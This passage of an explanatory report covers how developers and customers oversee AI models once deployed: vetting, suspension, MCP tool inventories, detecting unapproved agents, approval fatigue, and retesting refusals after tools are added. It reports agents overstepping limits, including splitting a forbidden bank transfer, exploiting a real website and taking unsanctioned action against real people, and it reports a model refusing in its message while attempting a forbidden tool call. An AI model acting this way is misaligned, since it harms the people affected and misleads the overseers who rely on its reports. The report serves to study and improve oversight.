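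| Model developer | Requests to its own API, if its terms let it read them | The interface, the users' real ages, and makers who buy through a reseller |

Privacy terms can further limit what the developer can see. A hospital or law firm might buy API access only if the developer agrees not to store its conversations. An automatic filter could still check each request as it arrived, but if it flagged one, nobody could go back and read the earlier conversation. The terms that protect patients would therefore also keep the developer from finding out that a product was badly designed.

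Developers mostly keep what they know about downstream use to themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they publish 100 kinds of information. The companies averaged 25% on usage data, such as the amount and type of use, and 29% on impact, which includes naming the five largest outside products built on the model. But they averaged 75% on safeguards and guidance for downstream developers.

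OpenAI earned one of the five points for usage data and one of the seven for impact. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, did far better, but both disclosed that they lack important information from their customers about how much people use their models and for what. The index gives a developer a point for admitting that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that holds it, so a high score may reflect openness about a gap rather than knowledge of the products. OpenAI may know much more about its customers than it publishes, but a parent or regulator can't use unpublished information.

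The average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41. Wan and colleagues had replaced or revised most of the questions, and 55 of the 100 were new, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean companies became that much more secretive.

Developers that release their models' weights can see the least of how those models are used. Anyone can run a downloaded copy on their own computers without sending any requests to the developer. Five of the 13 companies release the weights of their flagship models, and three of the five (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) scored zero on usage data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about downstream use. A developer that releases weights can't count the products that contain its model or cut off a product maker that misuses it. Before release, it has to assess the model as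 though somebody will remove every safeguard outside the weights and perhaps fine-tune away some of those inside them.

### Checking customers and their products

A developer that sells access through an API has more options, and it can start by asking new customers questions. For a test published in March 2026, PIRG staff signed up as developers with several AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, according to Futurism, and only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models or whether their product was for minors. The testers built chatbots for imaginary teddy bears in under 15 minutes each.

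NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG also found more than two dozen toys advertised as running on leading models. A seller might name a famous model just to attract buyers, so the advertisements don't prove which models the toys use, but they give developers a list of products to investigate. For example, Google's terms ban the use of its Gemini API in products for under-18s, but Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* names toys that are said to use it.

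**Vetting** could cover more than a customer's identity and payment details. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) contrasts a multinational with lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment platform that uses an off-the-shelf AI tool and can barely oversee it. A developer could ask customers who will handle complaints and who can switch the product off. But customers can easily invent answers, and long questionnaires would slow down thousands of harmless customers.

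**A use-case declaration** is a publisher's written statement of the intended product and audience, such as "study app, ages 16 and over, no tools". It records the publisher's plan at the time of signing, so it goes out of date if the publisher later advertises the app to schools. Even a false declaration has some value, because the developer can compare it with the app's traffic and has clear grounds to act if they don't match.

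**Traffic analysis** looks for that mismatch in the requests themselves. Frequent mentions of homework and bedtime would be odd for a product that its maker had declared as accounting software. The method works poorly when a reseller combines many products under one account. Suppose a reseller passes on 10 million conversations a day, of which 10,000 come from a toy. A filter flags 2% of the toy's conversations and 0.1% of all the others:

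| Source | Conversations a day | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toy | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| All other products | 9,990,000 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Whole account | 10,000,000 | 10,190 | 0.102% |

A developer that sees only the whole account would hardly notice a rise from 0.1% to 0.102%. If the reseller labelled each request with a product code, the developer could see that the toy's rate was twenty times the usual one, and the code wouldn't have to reveal any user's name. OpenAI faced this kind of problem in December 2025, when it had to look into whether the company Alilo was using its API at all after PIRG criticised Alilo's AI bunny.

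**Product sampling** means buying the finished product and testing it as a user would, which is how PIRG discovered Kumma's behaviour. This tests the persona, filters and microphone together. A developer can sample only the products it knows about, and cost limits how many it can test. The results may also quickly become outdated if the maker rewrites the system prompt.

A clean result from a small sample is weak evidence too. If a tester holds *n* typical conversations and none goes wrong, the highest harm rate *p* still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, follows from

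(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 harmless conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To support the office assistant's ceiling of 1.2 harmful conversations per million, the tester would need about 2.5 million of them. Sampling is a good way to find a bear that talks about sex within the hour, but it can't confirm that a product is as safe as the original assessment claimed.

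**Contract terms** can require a customer to use certain filters, report a change of audience and allow inspections, but they are hard to enforce. OpenAI's policies required companies to protect minors while Kumma was on sale, and OpenAI told PIRG that it offers tools for detecting harmful content. PIRG couldn't establish whether toy makers were required to use those tools, or whether they used them. Terms also bind only the company that agrees to them, so a reseller has to pass them on to its own customers. Outsiders have no contract to rely on. In Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, campaigners had to ask toy makers to disclose their safety testing voluntarily.

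### How suspending a customer works

Software that uses an API sends a secret key with each request to identify the customer. To suspend a customer, the model's developer disables the customer's keys or account, and the developer's servers then reject the product's requests. This can take effect within minutes and works on products people have already bought, whereas an ordinary toy recall works on those only if parents respond.

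A toy stays in the child's bedroom after the developer suspends its maker's account. It may stop talking, or the maker may connect it to a different model. Kumma's owners could already choose models from other companies, so losing GPT-4o didn't necessarily stop the bear from talking. FoloToy protected new buyers by halting sales, whichever model the bear would have used. A suspended maker might also open a new account under another name, which is easy where signing up takes only an email address and a credit card. If the maker buys access through a reseller, the developer has to identify the product and persuade the reseller to cut it off.

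A sudden suspension can hurt users as well. Apprentices who lost their study app would be inconvenienced, but someone who relied on a mental health chatbot might lose it in the middle of a crisis. The office assistant's developer could agree with its customers in advance on a warning and a deadline for minor breaches, stricter filters for serious ones, and an immediate cut-off where children are in danger. The contract could also require the product to show other sources of help whenever the model is unavailable.

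It should also set conditions for regaining access, such as a new test by someone other than the maker, on topics the maker doesn't know beforehand. Because the terms of FoloToy's suspension are secret, a parent who sees Kumma on sale again can't tell whether OpenAI set any such conditions.

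## Tracking the tools and permissions a model is given

A company that builds a model into a product at least has to open an account with someone who sells access, but an employee can connect the office assistant to her mailbox without telling anyone. The connection breaks the register's condition that no connected tool can change anything, even though the developer has released nothing new.

### How a model gets a tool

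The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work among several pieces of software. The application in which the employee types is the host. A server is a program, on her own computer or on the internet, that offers one or more tools. The host runs a separate client, a component that manages the connection, for each server. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, describe the sequence, which for a mailbox would go roughly like this:

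1. The employee adds the mailbox server to the application's settings. The client connects to it, and the two exchange protocol versions and lists of the features they support.
2. The client asks the server which tools it has, using a request named "tools/list". The server returns each tool's name and input format, usually with a description. One entry might be "send_email", which takes a recipient, a subject and a text.
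3. The application shows these entries to the model along with the employee's request.
4. The employee writes, "Tell my landlord I am moving out." The model picks "send_email" and fills in the three fields.
5. The application may ask the employee to approve the call, depending on its settings. The client then passes the call to the server, which sends the message.
6. The server returns a result, and the model either requests another call or answers the employee.

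The model only produces text, and the software around it turns that text into an email. That software usually has the employee's access rights. According to MCP's documentation, quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a local server "runs with your user account permissions". A badly written mailbox server on her laptop could therefore also open her other files.

A server's list of tools can change after a user connects it. Guo and colleagues explain that the server can notify the application when this happens, so that the model always has the latest list. A server that could only search a user's mail last month may be able to delete it today. Whether the user is asked to approve the change depends on the application.

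Users can also give a model tools before its developer does. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) reports that somebody published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. A safety assessment that considered only the tools a developer had built would have missed several months of calendar use.

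### The shift from reading to acting

Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected public MCP servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and from Smithery, an online catalogue. A language model checked 73,338 candidates and kept 19,388 as real servers. These servers offered 177,436 tools, created from November 2024 to February 2026. The model then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do.

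| Type of tool | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: reads data | Search for concert tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning: analyses data or ideas | Work through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action: changes something outside the model | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, whereas a narrow tool works with one service, such as a calendar. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved action tools.

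Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and about 90% of server downloads. Most action tools support work of medium consequence, such as administering computer systems. Finance is the main exception. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Agents increasingly help write the tools that other agents use. Stein looked for traces of AI assistance in each server's public history, such as a coding agent credited as co-author. The share of new servers with such traces in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. This probably understates the true share, because many programmers who use AI leave no trace of it. An office manager who can't program may soon be able to ask an agent for a tool that connects the assistant to the firm's accounts, and no public catalogue would list it.

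Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each checked 100 of the tools, and they agreed with the model on 81% of the labels for reading, reasoning or acting. Random errors at that rate would make a rise from 27% to 65% harder to see, but wouldn't produce one. The usage figures are less certain, because Stein counted downloads and couldn't observe tool calls. Download data existed for only 3,854 of the servers, and Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a mailbox server has one tool that searches mail and four that send, move, label or delete it, someone who installs it only to search would add one use to the count for reading and four to the count for acting.

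The early figures may also be too high. Stein read the tool lists of older servers only once, in October 2025, and applied them to downloads from earlier months. If servers tended to gain action tools over time, the share in 2024 was below 27% and the rise was steeper than reported.

The downloads exclude private tools and the ready-made connectors that a chatbot's users can switch on with a click. Staff who use the office assistant are more likely to click a connector than to install a package, so the figures reflect their tool use less well than programmers'. The study is good evidence that programmers have turned towards tools that act, but it doesn't measure how many of the office assistant's customers have done so.

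### Many tools for the same job

Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, searched 17 marketplaces, websites that list MCP servers. They found 368,754 usable listings but only 124,267 different servers, so the average server appeared about three times. They extracted 1,328,233 tools from the servers' source code, 7.5 times as many as Stein found. Much of the difference arises because Stein used fewer sources and counted only the tools mentioned in a server's description. Tang and colleagues classed only 15% of tools as software development, partly because they define it more narrowly than Stein and count infrastructure, data and the web separately.

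They sorted 953,172 of the tools into 58,915 functions. One function, sending a message through Gmail, had 18 tools. Of the sorted tools, 98.5% had at least one alternative with the same function, and 74.1% had at least 20. These figures are approximate, because a language model that checked a sample judged only 85% of the alternatives to be comparable.

A firm that blocks one Gmail tool by name leaves 17 others available. To keep the assistant from sending mail, the firm has to block every tool that can send it, so it needs to know what each connected tool does.

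A test of one tool also doesn't cover its alternatives. Tang and colleagues ran an automated security check on the tools' code and compared ten groups of tools in detail. In each group, some tools raised alerts and others raised none. The alerts are possible weaknesses that nobody has confirmed. The researchers chose the ten groups to cover every type of alert, so the comparison doesn't show how common such differences are. If an employee replaces a tested mailbox tool with another, the assistant can still do the same things, but the evidence about the old tool's code doesn't apply to the new one.

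### Finding agents that nobody approved

An organisation can record only the tools it knows about. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 programmers' computers in which about half the programmers had at least one MCP server installed, some of them outside any central inventory. The two researchers studied how a company could find unapproved agents on its Windows computers, and each of the usual sources of evidence has a gap:

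| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of installed software | Known products | A short script that an employee wrote |
| Network traffic | A connection to an AI company | Which program opened it, and models that run on the laptop itself |
| Behaviour of programs | A program that goes online and runs commands | Whether the program uses AI at all |
| Settings files | MCP servers that someone has connected | Whether anyone uses them |

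Behaviour looks like the most promising source, because an agent typically alternates between exchanging messages with a model and running commands. But ordinary programming tools also go online and run commands. Canale and Soulis demonstrated this problem using "behavioural twins", pairs of scripts that do the same things in the same order, except that one contacts an AI model and the other contacts, say, a software library, so a rule based only on behaviour has to flag both or neither.

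Their own program, Agent Detector, also checks which service a program contacts, along with settings, installed software and traces of past use. They tested it on one computer with twelve synthetic agents and nine harmless tasks, three of which were twins. Running with an ordinary user's permissions, it found every agent in at least three of five runs and flagged none of the harmless tasks. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged all three twins.

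These results overstate how well the detector works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected it after seeing its mistakes on some of the same tests, and they scanned most agents within seconds of starting them, whereas in normal use it scans once an hour. When they scanned at random moments for an agent that connected to its model only occasionally, the detector found it in 15 of 40 scans, or 37.5%. If such an agent runs for an hour each day, one scan a day will coincide with it. If each scan has an independent chance of finding it, the chance of doing so within five working days is 1 − (1 − 0.375)⁵, or about 90%. Scans at fixed times may not be independent, however. In the main tests, they kept reaching the same agent at nearly the same point in its cycle, and in one set of five runs they missed it every time. Varying the time of the scan would help. The detector can also miss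 agents that run very briefly, run in an isolated part of the computer, or reach a model through a service it doesn't recognise.

Agent Detector notifies the user of the company's AI policy but blocks nothing, because Canale and Soulis expect that blocking would push people towards tools that are harder to detect. The office assistant's developer can't install such a program on its customers' computers. But applications send tool descriptions to the model, so a developer that runs the model on its own servers can count the tools in those requests if its privacy terms allow this. It would then know that a customer had connected "send_email", but not whether anyone checked the messages.

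### How approval habits change

Permissions can change while the list of tools stays the same. Two employees may both have connected "send_email", but one approves each message before it is sent and the other has ticked a box that allows them all.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, more often let it act without asking for approval. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with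 around ten sessions.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but differently, by watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be enough for changes to a file, which a programmer can usually undo, but it is too late to step in once an email has gone out. With "send_email" connected, the claim that the office assistant's wrong answers do no damage by themselves holds only if someone checks each message before it is sent.

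The figures don't show that individual users change their habits. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had completed 750 sessions by publication in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Following the same users over time would show whether their habits change. If habits do change, a product can lose human review even if it gains no new users.

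Other evidence in the study suggests that supervision can loosen without a new model. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily rather than jumping with each model release, so Anthropic doubts that better models are the only cause.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. People were less often involved in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest ones (87%), so an average may overstate how much review the riskiest work gets. Claude made these classifications from individual calls, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a person checked the work later or whether an apparent payment was only a simulation.

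Asking users for approval also doesn't ensure that they check what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Safety depends on how many of the dangerous requests they reject.

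Let *u* be the share of dangerous actions that run without anyone being asked, and *c* the share that people catch when they are asked. The share that gets through is

u + (1 − u)(1 − c)

If people catch 90% of the dangerous requests they see, raising *u* from 20% to 40% increases the share that gets through from 28% to 46%. If they catch only 14%, the same change increases it from 89% to 92%. Turning off the prompts makes little difference when reviewers are careless, because they would have let most of the dangerous requests through anyway.

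The lower catch rate may be realistic. Hyrax, a vendor's blog, reports that people in a test by Anthropic caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate reportedly fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while an automated classifier caught 89% throughout. This is a second-hand account of a company's test of its own product, so an assessment shouldn't rely on it, but it is a good reason for a developer to measure the catch rate among its own users.

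Anthropic has since replaced manual approval with auto mode as the default for many customers. In auto mode, Claude makes the permission decisions, while other safeguards monitor actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a trial in March, and it became the default on several plans in August. In Anthropic's tests, it did at least as well as manual review on every measure. Even if that is right, an assessment that relied on a person approving each command can no longer do so for users who kept the default settings. The developer would have to replace the claim about human review with one about auto mode's classifier, and support it with different evidence.

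### Keeping a tool inventory

A tool inventory lists everything an agent can use and the conditions under which it may use it. Suppose one of the office assistant's customers wants to connect it to several services. The inventory might begin like this:

| Tool | Reads or acts | Scope | Can someone undo it? | Whose credentials | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Reads | One mailbox | Nothing to undo | The employee's | Nobody |
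| Send mail | Acts | One mailbox | No | The employee's | The employee, for each message |
| Edit calendar | Acts | One calendar | Yes | The employee's | Nobody |
| Use web browser | Both | Any website | Depends on the site | Any account logged in to the browser | The employee, for each form |
| Pay invoice | Acts | One bank account | Rarely | The company's | The finance manager, for each payment |

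Each tool needs its own row, because a single server may offer one tool that searches mail and another that deletes it. The credentials column shows where the assistant could give people access they don't otherwise have. For example, an apprentice can't log in to the company's bank account, but he might be able to ask the assistant to make a payment. The only safeguard would then be the need for the finance manager's approval.

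The rows also affect one another. If the employee is logged in to her mail in the browser, the assistant could send a message through the website and bypass the approval attached to "send mail". A general-purpose tool therefore has to be treated as able to do everything its accounts allow. Combining tools that read with tools that act can also be risky. Stein points out that an agent is more likely to meet hostile instructions on the open web, and that it can carry them out only if it has a tool to act with. Someone should therefore review the whole set whenever a tool is added, and the model has to be tested with that set.

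A program can do much of the upkeep by requesting the tool list from every connected server once a day and comparing the names, descriptions and input formats with the previous day's. It should alert the head of security, who owns this row of the register, to any difference. This check won't detect changes to a server's code that leave the tool list unchanged. For servers on the company's own computers, the inventory can also record the software version. For a server that someone else runs, the customer may have to rely on a contract or repeat its tests from time to time.

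The approval column needs evidence of what staff actually do. The application's logs can show what share of sent messages staff approved beforehand, and the limit for that share would be 100%. The logs can't show whether staff read the messages. To test that, the customer could tell staff that it runs occasional checks, then insert drafts with an obvious fault, such as the wrong recipient, and block the system from sending them. If staff approve 8 out of 10 of these drafts, the inventory should record that their approval stops about 2 out of 10 bad messages.

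## Testing a model again after it gains tools

A customer that keeps a tool inventory knows that its office assistant can now send mail, edit a calendar and pay invoices. The developer's launch tests covered none of this, because they consisted of typed questions and written answers. Their results may not hold for an agent, for several reasons. With tools, the model can finish tasks it could previously only describe. It learned to refuse mainly from conversations, so it may still make harmful tool calls. The emails and web pages it reads may contain hostile instructions. Its mistakes also take effect without a person first reading the answer and acting on it.

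An agent's mistakes can also build on one another. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) describes a loop in which a web agent looks at a page, decides on a step, carries it out, for example by clicking a button, and then looks at the resulting page. If the agent misreads the first page, every later step may be based on that mistake, whereas a chatbot's user can point out an error after the first answer.

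### What tools add to a model's abilities

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more the same models can do on a computer when they have tools. The benchmark's 361 tasks use ordinary software such as spreadsheets and code editors. Installing an extension in a code editor, for instance, takes at least four steps with a mouse and keyboard but one with the right tool. The researchers ran each model with mouse and keyboard actions alone, then with the option of calling MCP tools as well. The table shows the share of tasks completed within 15 and 50 steps, averaged over three runs.

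| Model | 15 steps, no tools | 15 steps, with tools | 50 steps, no tools | 50 steps, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 20.5% | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3% | 20.4% | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4% | 15.8% | 13.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.4% | 31.3% | 33.8% | 39.1% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 27.9% | 32.0% | 34.0% | 38.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 35.3% | 40.1% | 43.3% |

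All six models improved, but by very different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score nearly tripled at 15 steps. Its score rose from 6.3% to 24.9% on tasks for which the researchers had judged a tool useful, but barely changed on the others (9.8% to 9.9%). On tasks that called for four rounds of tool use, Claude 4 Sonnet never succeeded with mouse and keyboard alone, but succeeded 16.7% of the time with tools. A safety claim that relied on a model being unable to complete such tasks would have become false when someone connected the tools.

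The study doesn't measure the whole step from chat to agent, because the models could already click and type without the added tools. The gains it reports may also be larger than ordinary tools would bring, because the researchers made some of the tools from code that had already solved the benchmark's own tasks, although they removed tools that fitted only one task. Newer models have since replaced all six models tested.

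Adding tools doesn't always improve a model's score. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could choose from all 158 tools, instead of only those for the application in use, its score at 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Shuffling the order of the tool descriptions gave a score of 22.7%, though the small difference from 20.5% may be chance. A developer therefore has to test with the tools that customers connect, since results for a shorter or longer list may not apply.

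### Whether refusals carry over to tool calls

Researchers have suspected since at least 2024 that agents carry out requests that the same models refuse in chat. *AgentHarm* (2024) introduced a set of harmful tasks that require several tool calls, with harmless stand-ins for the real tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that in an early study of browser agents by Kumar and colleagues, an agent based on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, although the model refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts for that result, so it reflects the effects of both the browser and the rewording.

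Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open-weight models harmful requests from AgentHarm and changed only the instructions and tools around each request. The first setting was ordinary chat. The second added a system prompt written for an agent, but no tools. In the third, the model could see the tools but was told to answer in prose. In the fourth, it was told to carry out the request with the tools.

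| Model | Refused in chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
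| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points between the first setting and the last. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused nearly the same share of requests in chat, but when given tools and told to use them, Llama refused 9.6% and Gemma 78.0%. A developer comparing only their chat results would have missed this difference.

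The agent prompt alone made little difference, but making the tools visible lowered refusals in every model, by 6 to 39 points. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) had said it was unclear which part of an agent's setting weakens refusals. These results suggest that the presence of tools accounts for a good part of the effect, and the instruction to use them accounts for much of the rest.

Refusals began to fall at the same step where the scoring method changed, so the change in scoring could instead explain the drop. An AI judge rated the answers in the two settings without tools, while a program looked for harmful tool calls in the two settings with them. But the program would probably miss harmful answers in prose and count them as refusals, which would make the drop look smaller than it was. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could, and models that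 reason before acting may behave differently.

To look for a cause, Rodríguez and colleagues compared the models' internal activations for harmful and harmless requests. They used the difference in chat to derive a score for how harmful a request appears in a model's activations. The score still worked when tools were present. In a random pair of one harmful and one harmless request, the harmful one scored higher 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. But with tools, it took a higher score for the models to refuse. The gap in refusal rates between chat and tool use was widest among the third of harmful requests that scored lowest, at 43 to 98 percentage points. A developer that retests only with flagrantly harmful requests will miss much of the change.

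Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and in versions for a model with tools. A program checked the tool calls against 20 forbidden actions, such as using a tool without the authorisation it requires. Their main measure counts only requests that a model refused in chat:

D = (chat refusals whose matching tool version led to an unsafe call) / (all chat refusals)

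Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, so D is 52%. The last two columns of the table give D for two of the system prompts the researchers tried, one neutral and one with safety reminders.

| Model | Refused in chat | D overall | D, neutral prompt | D, safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
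| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Safety reminders helped every model, Gemma most of all, but no model's rate of harmful calls fell to zero. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. This low rate is less reassuring because the model also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. If a developer improved such a model's use of tools, the model could make more harmful calls even if its refusal behavior stayed the same.

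The prompts for models with tools named specific tools and the chat prompts didn't, so the wording may explain part of D. Chance may also explain part of it, because a model can refuse a request once and accept it the next time. Running every chat request twice would show how often this happens without tools.

Most of these models are smaller than the ones behind leading products. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models of early 2026, but they compared what each model wrote with what it did in the same run, and most of their prompts were deliberate attempts to get past safeguards. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs, and in 211 of them (79%) it also attempted a forbidden tool call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7%. Someone who reads only an agent's final message may see a refusal and not know that the agent had already tried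 to act. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals fell from 80.7% to 69.9% when researchers reworded requests as tool operations, so the drop isn't confined to small models. Developers would have to measure how large it is in their newest models.

### Ordinary requests and blocked actions

An agent can break a rule even when its user means no harm. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a simulated bank that forbids transfers above $1,000 and forbids splitting larger sums to get around the limit. In one example, a model declined to transfer $2,000 when it had no tools, but made two $1,000 transfers when it had a payment tool. With tools, Llama 3.1 broke the rules on up to 85% of requests of one type.

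The comparison is weaker than this figure suggests. A model without a payment tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so the design of the chat runs ruled out such violations. The abstract also reports perfect compliance in chat for both models, but the results list rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of Mistral 7B's answers to some types of request. The study provides stronger evidence that agents can break clear rules on ordinary tasks than that tools alone cause them to.

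Its distinction between attempted and completed violations is useful for any retest. On requests that involved arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when the bank's software blocked them. When the software let them through, 41% of cases ended in a completed violation. Cartagena and Teixeira similarly found that blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data but had no detectable effect on how often models attempted the calls, though their test could have missed a reduction smaller than about 10 points. If a developer counts only completed harm, a product can appear safe because one tool blocks forbidden calls. A customer who then connects a similar tool without that block loses the protection.

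### When the new tool only reads

A web search tool can change what a model refuses by bringing in outside material. The office assistant's register allowed the tool on the reasoning that searching doesn't change anything. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared five models with and without retrieval (the ability to look things up), using two benchmarks on social bias and two on harmful requests. Refusals fell on all four when the models had retrieval. On the bias benchmarks, agents based on two small models often refused less than uncensored versions of those models. Adding safety instructions raised refusals moderately, but only one agent, on one benchmark, refused as often as it had without retrieval.

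Fewer refusals don't always mean more harm, especially on questions about bias, where a well-sourced answer may be better than none. But because the model refuses less with retrieval, a refusal rate measured without it no longer describes the product.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* suggests that instructions such as "search the web" make a model focus on finishing the task rather than judging whether it should. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) offers evidence for another explanation. It varied the page a model had fetched and estimated how likely the model was to open its answer with a refusal.

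| Model | Before the page | Page on the request's topic | Page on another topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83% | 18% | 77% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92% | 30% | 79% |

The models made the same kind of tool call for both pages, so the call can't explain the difference in results. The topic of the page apparently mattered much more. For each model, the test used 50 requests that had already shown the effect, so it helps explain the effect but can't show how common it is. For the office assistant, the apparent influence of topic means that a test mailbox full of random filler could give a falsely good result. The test messages have to cover the same subjects as the requests.

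Hostile instructions in the documents that tools return are a separate danger. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test for them because their setup applied pressure only through the user's prompt and couldn't insert instructions into those documents. A developer that repeats their comparison would have to add trials of this kind.

### Checking what the agent can reach

A test can also go wrong because the agent has more access than the testers believe. In an evaluation involving the security firm Irregular, OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them, and one model exploited a real website (Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*). On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents from its own misconfigured evaluations (Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet*).

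That same month, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents live internet access on purpose, with some safeguards switched off. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute hadn't anticipated how far the agents would go, and it hadn't specifically told them to avoid such behaviour. Testers therefore have to describe an agent's access correctly and also consider everything that access makes possible, including actions the task doesn't call for.

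### How many clean runs are enough

If *n* independent trials produce no harmful action, the harm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. In a heavily used product, even a low upper limit allows many harmful actions. The table assumes 100,000 runs a day.

| Trials with no harmful action | Upper limit on the rate | Harmful actions a day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
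| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

A developer that does *N* runs a day and accepts at most *k* harmful actions a day needs 3*N*/*k* trials with no harmful actions. If one harmful action occurs in *n* trials, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

Most developers can't check 300,000 agent runs, but they can concentrate on the runs that matter most. Suppose the office assistant's logs show that only 1,000 of its 100,000 daily runs send a message or make a payment. The developer can test that kind of run separately, and 3,000 clean trials would support an upper estimate of about one harmful message or payment a day. Those trials don't cover the other 99,000 runs, which might still leak information in an answer.

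Repeating the same few tasks doesn't produce independent trials. Cartagena and Teixeira gave each model 648 runs of legitimate requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted a forbidden call. If the runs were independent, this would limit the rate of such attempts to about 0.5%. But the runs came from only 12 scenarios, each run 54 times with different system prompts, wordings and monitoring. If a model nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, the evidence is closer to 12 trials than to 648, and 12 clean trials are consistent with a rate as high as about 22%. A developer with the budget for 3,000 runs will usually learn more from 3,000 different tasks than from 30 tasks repeated 100 times.

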